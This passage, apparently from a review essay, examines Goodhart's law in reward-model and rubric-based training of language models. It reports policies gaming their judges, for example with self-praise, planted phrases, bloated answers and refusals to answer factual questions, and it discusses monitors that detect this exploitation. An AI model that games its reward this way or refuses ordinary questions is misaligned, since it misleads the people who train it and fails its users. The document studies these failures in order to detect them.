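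Under Compactness, optimizing a proxy that omits a feature eventually pushes the reference score below any given level, if the feature's minimum is low enough. Neth objects that the minimum may not be low enough. The example with 2^x + 2^y satisfies Compactness, yet optimization improves on (2, 2) because y cannot go below zero. If y could fall to −1, the proxy's optimum would have a reference score of about 3.29, and optimization would lower the score of a world that started at (2, 2) as well.

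Neth also objects that Compactness excludes every reference whose scores have a floor. If no state can score below 0, every state within the cost limit scores at least 0. The set of these states is unbounded, because features can fall forever once their minimums are ignored. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which puts every score between 0 and 1 but keeps the states in the same order. Optimization from (3, 3) still lowers the score, from 0.998 to 0.986, but Compactness no longer holds. This objection is serious for chosen references, since many graders use a scale with a lowest mark.

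Neth proves that positive affine transformations preserve Compactness. These transformations multiply every score by the same positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and decision theorists normally treat utility functions related this way as equivalent. Neth therefore takes Compactness to require more than a ranking, and the squeezed scores confirm this. But Compactness doesn't require the full scale either. Once the ranking is fixed, it depends only on whether the scores have a floor, so cubing every score leaves it intact even though the relative sizes of the differences change.

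### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest reference score has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. In the example, the condition holds because the best state is (3.32, 3.32), where y is well above zero. Optimizing the proxy drives y to zero and therefore misses the best state. Neth supports the condition by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would leave something for those who had no representative.

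Minimal Balance still holds under any transformation that keeps the same states ranked highest, even if it reorders all the others. So a reference that supplies only a best outcome is enough to prove that the proxy's optimum falls short of that outcome. This is a weak kind of failure, because it applies even to a world that started at (2, 2) and that optimization improved.

*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. The best state with y = 0 scores about 4.25, which is worse than (3, 3) and better than (2, 2), so Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3) and fails for a start at (2, 2). When it holds, optimizing the proxy must end in a state worse than the start. Laidlaw and colleagues count this kind of loss as reward hacking when the start is the base policy. Actual Balance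 also implies Minimal Balance, because the best state is at least as good as the start and so better than any state with that unmentioned feature at its minimum.

Actual Balance still holds under every transformation that preserves the ranking. Neth adds that the ranking need not be complete. The argument requires only that the reference rank the starting state above the states in which the feature is at its minimum, and it need not rank those states against one another.

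### Proxies that mention everything

Neth acknowledges that a proxy can include every relevant feature and still go wrong, for instance by weighting the features wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every feature the reference depends on but may trade those features off differently than the reference does. They assume the feasible states are bounded. Optimizing such a proxy always leads to the frontier, where no feature can rise unless another falls. They prove that optimizing some proxy of this kind leads to a reference score at or below a given level exactly when some frontier state scores that low on the reference.

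In Neth's example, the frontier is the curve from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0), and the reference scores are lowest at its ends. The proxy 4x + y has its maximum at (4, 2), where the reference score is 6. The proxy 19x + y has its maximum at (4.25, 0), the same point as if y were left out. Again a ranking is enough to tell whether a loss is possible, because optimizing a proxy of this kind can lead to a state worse than the start if the reference ranks some frontier state below the start. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

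### What the ranking has to rank

AI judges do not always give a consistent ranking. A judge's preferences are *non-transitive* if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such preferences in GPT-4-Turbo and more of them in the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. In GPT-4-Turbo, they were generally more common when the competing models were close in quality, as successive checkpoints of one training run often are. Both judges are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

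If a judge's preferences are circular, there may be no best outcome for Minimal Balance to refer to. The argument from Actual Balance still works as long as the judge prefers the starting state to every state in which the neglected feature is at its minimum. A developer whose judge is inconsistent is therefore safer comparing every checkpoint with the base policy than looking for the best one overall.

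A ranking of single outcomes does not always determine how to rank policies, as the earlier example with four outcomes showed. Neth's model has no uncertainty, and each state is a complete outcome. An appendix extends the model to uncertain prospects by treating each feature as an expected value, so the reference must then rank whole prospects. But developers often collect judgments that compare two answers to the same prompt. If one model corrects a factual error on one prompt and another model improves the style on a different prompt, developers can't tell from these judgments which improvement matters more.

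Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can systematically recover the most preferred model from ordinal comparisons between answers alone. To supply the missing information, they collected 25,000 numerical judgments by asking people how much they would pay. Neth's proof may need only a ranking, but a developer who starts from single answers may need numbers to obtain that ranking.

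### When the size of a loss matters

A ranking can show that a loss occurred, but not whether it was large enough to justify a costly remedy. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the best feasible score minus the score at the proxy's optimum. In the example it is 2.40 from any starting point, so maximizing the reference directly would be worthwhile if it cost less than 2.40 on the same scale. *Actual proxy loss* is the score at the start minus the score at the proxy's optimum, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Neth assumes that utility and cost are unique up to positive affine transformations, because the comparison is meaningless if someone can stretch one part of the scale and not another.

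Results about averages need numbers for the same reason. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Their baseline, which resembles Neth's starting point, is the best average reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. They interpret it as the value of the designer's position before anyone deploys an AI, and define a catastrophe as an average reward below a threshold set at or below this baseline. Rewards in their model lie between −1 and 1, so their proof of serious harm doesn't need Compactness's assumption that things can get worse without limit.

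Numerical scores also matter for distinguishing benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which form occurs depends on how common extreme values of the goal are compared with extreme values of the proxy's error. A reference that only ranks outcomes gives no information about this, because stretching or compressing its scores can change how common extreme values are without changing the ranking.

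### The price of a chosen reference

Replacing true utility with a chosen reference weakens the premise that minimizing the unmentioned features is bad. Neth defends that premise by arguing that features nobody can measure often matter and that the status quo usually has some merit. In one example, a university department maximizes its number of publications and floods the journals with variations of the same paper. Most people would agree that its research has got worse. With a chosen reference, the premise is only that the outcome is bad by that reference, and the conclusion is limited in the same way, so someone who rejects the reference can accept the whole proof and still deny that anything went wrong.

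In return, the premise becomes easier to check. Nobody can look up the true value of a department's research, but the department head could ask a chosen committee whether it prefers last year's papers to this year's. The answer will depend on which committee is chosen. If the committee cared only about the number of papers, it would duplicate the proxy, and neither Minimal Balance nor Actual Balance could hold.

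These results also describe the long-run state that optimization approaches, not how quickly it gets there. Neth notes that estimating the speed would require further assumptions about the route. On the route from (3, 3) in the table, the proxy rises by 1.25 in total, and the reference score is still at or above its starting level after the first 1.00 of that rise. A developer who stopped there would have 80 percent of the proxy's gain with no net loss in the reference score. Neth advises stopping once things get worse, but this depends on someone noticing the decline in time, and the theorems don't show when it will begin.

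## Experiments in which the reference is fixed by design

Researchers can find out when the reference score starts to decline by checking it repeatedly during optimization, but this takes far more scores than they could afford to collect from human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by deciding in advance to treat one fixed reward model's scores as correct.

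### A model in place of human judges

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT. In each pair, the answer with the higher gold score counted as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

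They shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and they measured gold scores in standard deviations. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fit the gold score R:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

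The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold score improves, and β reflects how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both come from fitting the formula to data and depend on the method and the proxy.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 under best-of-n sampling, the gold score is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
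| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Four samples already give 64 percent of the peak gold score. Going from 147 samples, where the score peaks, to 1,000 lowers it by only 5 percent. At 60,000 samples the score is a third below its peak, and at about 24 million the gold model rates the selected answers no higher than a single random answer.

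Whatever the coefficients, the gold score returns to zero in the best-of-n formula at twice the peak's d, which is four times its KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, the score returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start of training, where its slope would be infinite.

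The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The best evidence for the formula is that it still predicted the gold score accurately when they extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. More data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

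They also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the base policy. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it helped the gold score no more than stopping early would have. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Collecting fresh labels looks more promising. If developers retrain the proxy k times during training, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gold score of βd ln k, assuming the coefficients stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up.

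Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. In some runs they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators. As one remedy, they trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. With best-of-n sampling, this removed the downturn up to 12,500 samples, the most they tested, even with the mislabeled comparisons.

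### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from the base policy, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly like

√min{ln M, K}.

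The formula takes the smaller of two limits on how much a policy can gain in gold score. In the theoretical model, the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K), roughly the gain from drawing e^K random answers and keeping the best. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest. If only a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can gain at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

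This suggests that the KL budget K should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify at most 2.3 more nats. The guaranteed gain in their theorem grows more slowly with M, and by that standard the same increase in data justifies only about 1.2 more nats. Computing an actual budget also requires a value for p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how far data about some prompts help with others.

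Their formula levels off once K exceeds ln M, whereas the gold score in the earlier experiments fell. The theory assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data. With such a proxy, the expected gold score always equals the expected proxy score, so further optimization cannot do harm. Real proxies don't use the data this well. The formula therefore gives the best result that a given amount of data could achieve, and a developer still has to find where the gold score peaks for their own proxy.

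To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any number of samples. A linear function of √ln M fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.970 to 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit). When random noise changed a third of the labels, R² was still 0.947 to 0.963. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n sampling with an idealized form of reinforcement learning, calculated from the same answers.

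These fits are strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with the amount of data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √ln M has an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for ln M and 0.803 for √M. With noisy labels, ln M fits that proxy slightly better than √ln M. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √ln M fits significantly better than ln M.

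The fits also test only the dependence on M, and Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts, so the curve may reflect the value of new prompts more than that of extra comparisons on old ones. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### Planting a known fault in the judge

Experiments with a gold model fix the reference but don't control which mistakes the proxy makes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed, CHERRL, that controls both. An AI judge grades each answer against a rubric, and this "clean" score serves as the reference. A second judge checks for a feature chosen in advance, and any answer with that feature earns a bonus of 0.5. The policy trains on the clean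 score plus any bonus.

The planted features were particular words, a fixed format, a friendly tone and praise for the answer itself. The researchers tried each on instruction-following tasks and health questions, for a total of eight training runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy. In six runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its total score kept climbing while the clean score fell or leveled off. In the other two, it never learned to, perhaps because the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the policy to discover it.

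They date the start of exploitation to the step at which the average gap between the total and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers that show the feature have both passed a threshold. The start ranged from step 68 for friendly closings on health questions to step 478 for self-praise on instruction-following tasks. Exploitation usually began sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training, though six runs are limited evidence for a general rule.

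The gap in CHERRL is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, because the clean score is part of both totals and cancels out. The dates therefore mark a growing gap, which does not require the clean score to fall. Separate benchmarks give some evidence of harm. All three exploitative policies from the instruction-following runs scored below the original model on an instruction-following test. On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1, but the other two exploitative policies from the health runs finished slightly above the original. A policy trained without any bonus reached 47.4, so these two still gained less than they could have.

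Because the starting steps are known, CHERRL can also be used to test detectors. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from the six runs, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. The agent compared early and late steps, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrowed down when it took hold. The best version of the agent was off by 120 steps in total, an average of 20 per run. Of those steps, 82 came from one run in which the planted format spread so gradually that the start could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold.

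General coding agents given the same files were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. A simpler monitor read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps, judging each step in isolation, and missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Showing it the total scores didn't help.

The specialized agent was better at identifying when the problem started than what it was. In a run that gave a bonus for a stock closing phrase, it reported that answers were getting too long, even though it cited the phrase as evidence. The policy exploited the bonus in all six runs, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

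### A verdict that cannot be wrong

One prompt in Gao and colleagues' paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-n sampling picks "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it picks an answer about how potholes let in water and damage passing vehicles, which scores 0.55. The second answer is better by the experiment's definition, which is having a higher gold score, though most people would say that the extra optimization had replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

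The researchers could still have misestimated the gold score, for instance by averaging over too few prompts, but the score itself was correct by stipulation. A reference that people use because they think it more accurate than the proxy, such as a panel of stronger judges, could itself be wrong. If the panel preferred the pothole to the sponge, that would be a reason to trust it less and to reconsider the verdicts based on it, whereas the same preference in the gold model would not invalidate the experiment's results.

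Unlike a panel of stronger judges, a gold model has to relate to the proxies as people relate to ordinary reward models. It can do this even if it is a poor judge of, for example, riddles. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies to simulate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

### What carries over to human judgment

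The results most likely to carry over concern how well a proxy learns from labels. Whether the labels come from people or from a gold model, the proxy is trained on a limited number and must then score answers unlike those in its training data. Larger proxies and more data should therefore help in both cases, and they have helped with several different gold models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. With 64 samples, the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match fell from 42 percent for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17 percent for those trained on 80,000.

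The shape of the decline is less predictable. When Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the gold score's gain was 41 to 66 percent smaller than the proxy's. But the gold score mostly leveled off instead of falling, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the leveling off to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift. A developer with different models and settings therefore can't rely on earlier experiments to show where the gold score will peak, or whether it will fall at all.

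These experiments also leave out failures caused by flawed human labels. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can differ from what people want, because annotators may choose an answer that only appears to match their intent. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. When the gold score is the standard, there is no intent behind the labels that they could fail to match. The loss in practice could therefore be larger than in the experiment.

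Another difference is that gold models and proxies are often closely related. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on Reddit users' votes for short stories. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out story pairs. They compared proxies that judge immediately with proxies that reason first. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but policies trained with the immediate proxies reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings.

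The gold model also gives its verdicts immediately, and all the models come from the same Qwen3 family, so some of this advantage could reflect similarities between the models. When a different judge compared the two kinds of policy, it preferred stories from the policies trained with immediate proxies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training began with the same line. The gold model only compares pairs of stories written for the same prompt, so it cannot penalize repetition across prompts, which a person reading the whole collection would notice at once. Raychev and colleagues therefore present their ranking as conditional on the gold model, not as a finding about what people would prefer.

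Remedies may not carry over from one reference to another either. Coste and colleagues found that using the lowest score among several proxies worked, as measured by their gold model. Wang, Du and colleagues tried a version with two proxies from different model families and had outside AI judges compare the trained policy with the base policy. The judges preferred the trained policy 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent without the remedy. The two setups differ in many ways, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to test a remedy against more than one reference.

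Some findings hardly depend on the gold model, because a reader can recognize the failure without any reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues also asked their two policies ordinary factual questions. Before reinforcement learning, the policies left 10 and 21 percent of them unanswered. After training against one of the proxies, they left 67 and 98 percent unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

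### From "gold" to "true"

Gao and colleagues define the ground truth as the gold model's output when they describe their method. But in their abstract they warn that optimizing a proxy too much can hinder "ground truth performance", which someone who reads only the abstract could take as a measurement of real quality. Coste and colleagues use "true reward" for the gold model in their abstract and for human preferences later. Aouad and colleagues introduce the gold reward as an encoding of human preferences, then use a 70-billion-parameter model in its place and call this "real-world annotation".

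Wang, Du and colleagues go further and state that their two gold models "define true quality". The models disagree with each other on 8.6 percent of the pairs in a test set, and with outside AI judges on about 13 to 15 percent. Where the two models disagree, they cannot both be correct definitions of true quality. The researchers average the two scores, but this only adds a third definition.

The CHERRL paper calls its gold reward r_true and describes its starting dates as ground truth, although an appendix warns against reading them as absolute human ground truth. Two of the researchers also graded answers from 24 training steps by hand. The clean judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper concludes that the clean score accurately mirrors human judgment. This check would be unnecessary if the clean judge were the reference only by stipulation.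 By including it, Wang, Hao and colleagues treat the clean judge as more accurate than the proxy, but a small sample graded by the researchers themselves is modest support for that claim.

Later summaries can drop the stipulation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the results of Gao and colleagues as a growing gap between proxy and true reward, and adds, "This proves Goodhart's law". The experiments showed only that policies that optimize an imitation of a particular reward model eventually get lower scores from that reward model. They did not show whether the policies' answers also got worse for the people reading them. Testing that would require a reference that those people have some reason to trust.

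## Experiments that check a training judge against stronger judges

Two studies from 2026 check a training judge against stronger models, which readers have some reason to trust. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three stronger models, and Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *Rubric Dropout*, use one. Both teams describe their reference as stronger than the training judge but not as ground truth, so in effect both define Goodhart failure relative to a chosen reference. The studies are not fully independent, since they share an author, a source of rubrics and one training judge.

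### How a rubric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is simplest when a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic. No program can check medical advice, so developers attach a rubric to each prompt and have an AI judge decide which criteria an answer meets. Yang and colleagues print the rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, an elbow joint injury. Its 16 criteria include giving the range from 1 to 4 years, using two technical names for the injury at least twice each, and providing a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, although the answer is also supposed to be brief.

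Criteria with positive weights describe things an answer should do, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. The reward is the weight of the positive criteria the answer meets plus the weight of the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight, with all weights taken as absolute values. If a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

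In both studies, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Training this way takes so many judgments that developers often settle for a cheap judge. The reward can then rise because the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet, or because the rubric rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues test for these two problems separately.

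### A panel that has to agree

They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts and another on 19,806 science prompts. They ran each experiment once with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its grades were not used in training. The panel received the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any difference in score comes from how the judges apply the rubric.

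Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1 percent in both subjects. By the panel's standard, the weak judge was more often too lenient than too strict, especially in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit given by the training judge as incorrect only if all three panel members reject it. They therefore describe their error rates as lower bounds on the true rate. The rates are lower than a majority vote of the same panel would give, but they may not be lower than human graders would give, because all three models can make the same mistake. The researchers concede that they cannot rule this out.

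They also compared each model with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or unmet. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts as a macro-F1 score.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
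| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, under the unanimity rule | 80.5 | 80.3 |

These results support the claim that the panel is stronger than the weak judge, but barely support the claim that it is stronger than the strong judge. The strong judge scores higher than one panel member in both subjects and almost as high as the panel as a whole, so this check gives little reason to trust the panel over the strong judge when they disagree.

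The experts had also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, under different rubrics. Their grades show that the panel is generally competent at applying rubrics, but not how well it grades a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with another judge.

### The exploitation rate

As training continues, the training judge credits the policy with criteria that it used to miss. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that the panel unanimously rejects:

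exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N.

The sums run over all criteria on all test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion and 0 otherwise. For example, if the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and all three panel members reject a subset with a total weight of 4, the rate is 40 percent.

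Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

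The rate is the share of new credit that is incorrect, so it can rise without any increase in the amount of incorrect credit. If one interval brings 60 points of correct credit and 40 of incorrect credit, the rate is 40 percent. If a later interval brings 10 and 20, the rate is 67 percent, even though the incorrect credit has halved. So it helps to look at the panel's own score as well. In the weak-judge medical run, that score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the weak judge's score kept climbing. The gap between the two scores grew, but the panel's score fell slightly at most.

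Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 diagnose all 53,447 credits that the training judges gave incorrectly in the four runs. In 36 percent of cases, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part requirement. In 35 percent, it had credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29 percent it had accepted a related but different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. All three types involve reading the rubric less literally than the panel did. An answer that only implies a warning fails a literal reading, but it may serve a patient nearly as well as one that states it.

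An outside benchmark gives some evidence that the divergence is not specific to this panel. HealthBench consists of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 did the grading here. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. The weak-judge run lost about 19 percent of its gain after the peak. (The paper reports 25 percent, which doesn't match its own table.) Mahmoud and colleagues take this to confirm a loss of quality, but the loss is only relative to the peak. The final policy still scores well above the base policy, so by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition no reward hacking has occurred on this benchmark.

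Consulting three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They gave the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This difference estimates a KL divergence, and it shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the difference's movement toward zero correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, though the evidence that it works comes from comparing it with the panel.

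The same test shows how much a rubric score depends on whether the model has access to the rubric's criteria. The untrained base model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the medical rubrics, about twice the best score the weak-judge policy reached without them.

### The same judges without the rubric

A panel that applies the same rubric as the training judge cannot detect a fault in the rubric. To look for one, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the final policy of the strong-judge medical run with the base model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 70 percent of the 432 prompts where both comparisons produced a winner.

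The judges without the rubric also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved only completeness. A plausible explanation is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight is on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6 percent is on criteria that reward it for being correct or leaving something out. Over training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that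 they did not test the explanation by changing the rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine and attributes it to how developers add up the criteria. Under a weighted sum, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with unrequested advice. The researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting all of them. With the ordinary sum, training lowered a score for appropriateness, based on physicians' criteria, from 54.1 to 26.0. With the grouped criteria, the score fell to 34.9. The way the criteria are added up therefore accounts for about a third of the loss, and the rest may have other causes.

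Whether training failed in the strong-judge medical run depends on the reference evaluator. Training succeeded according to the panel with the rubric and according to HealthBench, where the score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, but the panel without the rubric rated the trained model below the untrained one. Both panels consist of the same models, so their disagreement comes from their instructions rather than a difference in capability. Anyone who names a reference evaluator should therefore specify its instructions as well as its model.

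The judges without the rubric also received instructions. Their prompt lists the five qualities in the table, several of which count against long answers. It ends with an instruction to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, lower than a shorter and fully accurate one. The longer response in that instruction closely resembles the trained model's answers. The judges still had to find the errors themselves, but the researchers influenced how heavily the errors would count.

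On HealthBench prompts, the reversal is much weaker. When both comparisons had a winner, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model 68 percent of the time, and judges without it preferred the base model 57 percent of the time. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5 percent of their weight to correctness and to things an answer should leave out, which fits the explanation that the training rubrics neglect these.

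Even without a rubric, judges don't share a single neutral standard. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared the same pairs of answers without a rubric. Each pair had one answer from the untrained model and one from a model trained on rubric rewards. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answer, excluding ties and cases where the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

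| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, one judge rated training an almost complete success and the other an almost complete failure. In writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained model, so a rubric-trained model can still win when the judge doesn't have the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also reports that judges without the training rubric rated rubric-trained systems slightly higher than their counterparts, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those judges had a model answer to compare against, which is another kind of reference.

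Mahmoud and colleagues call their medical result reward hacking because the policy moved away from "the intended target of response quality". This goes further than a relativized definition allows, as it assumes that the judges without the rubric are closer to the target than the judges with it. There is a good argument for that assumption, since the rubric's quality is in dispute and the judges who apply it take its quality for granted. But someone who wants an exhaustive answer could reasonably side with the rubric. The experiment establishes that training raised one score and lowered another, but not what a developer should do about the conflict.

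### A second judge throughout training

Mahmoud and colleagues made the comparison without a rubric mainly to see the end result of training, while Yang and colleagues compare scores throughout training. Every 20 steps, their policy answers a fixed set of test questions, and two judges grade the answers. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplies the proxy score. The "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much, so they can afford it for occasional checks but not for training. Yang and colleagues call the gold judge's score their best available estimate of true quality, whereas earlier experiments stipulated that their gold reward models were correct.

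The test questions and rubrics come from the benchmarks HealthBench-Hard (medicine) and ResearchQA (science), and none of the test prompts appear in the training data. A policy that had only memorized what the training rubrics reward for particular prompts would therefore gain little on the test. But both judges apply the same benchmark rubrics, so a fault in those rubrics would affect both scores.

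In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the two scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell to about 28 percent, while the proxy climbed to 72 percent, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. The gold score fell much further in science, from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600.

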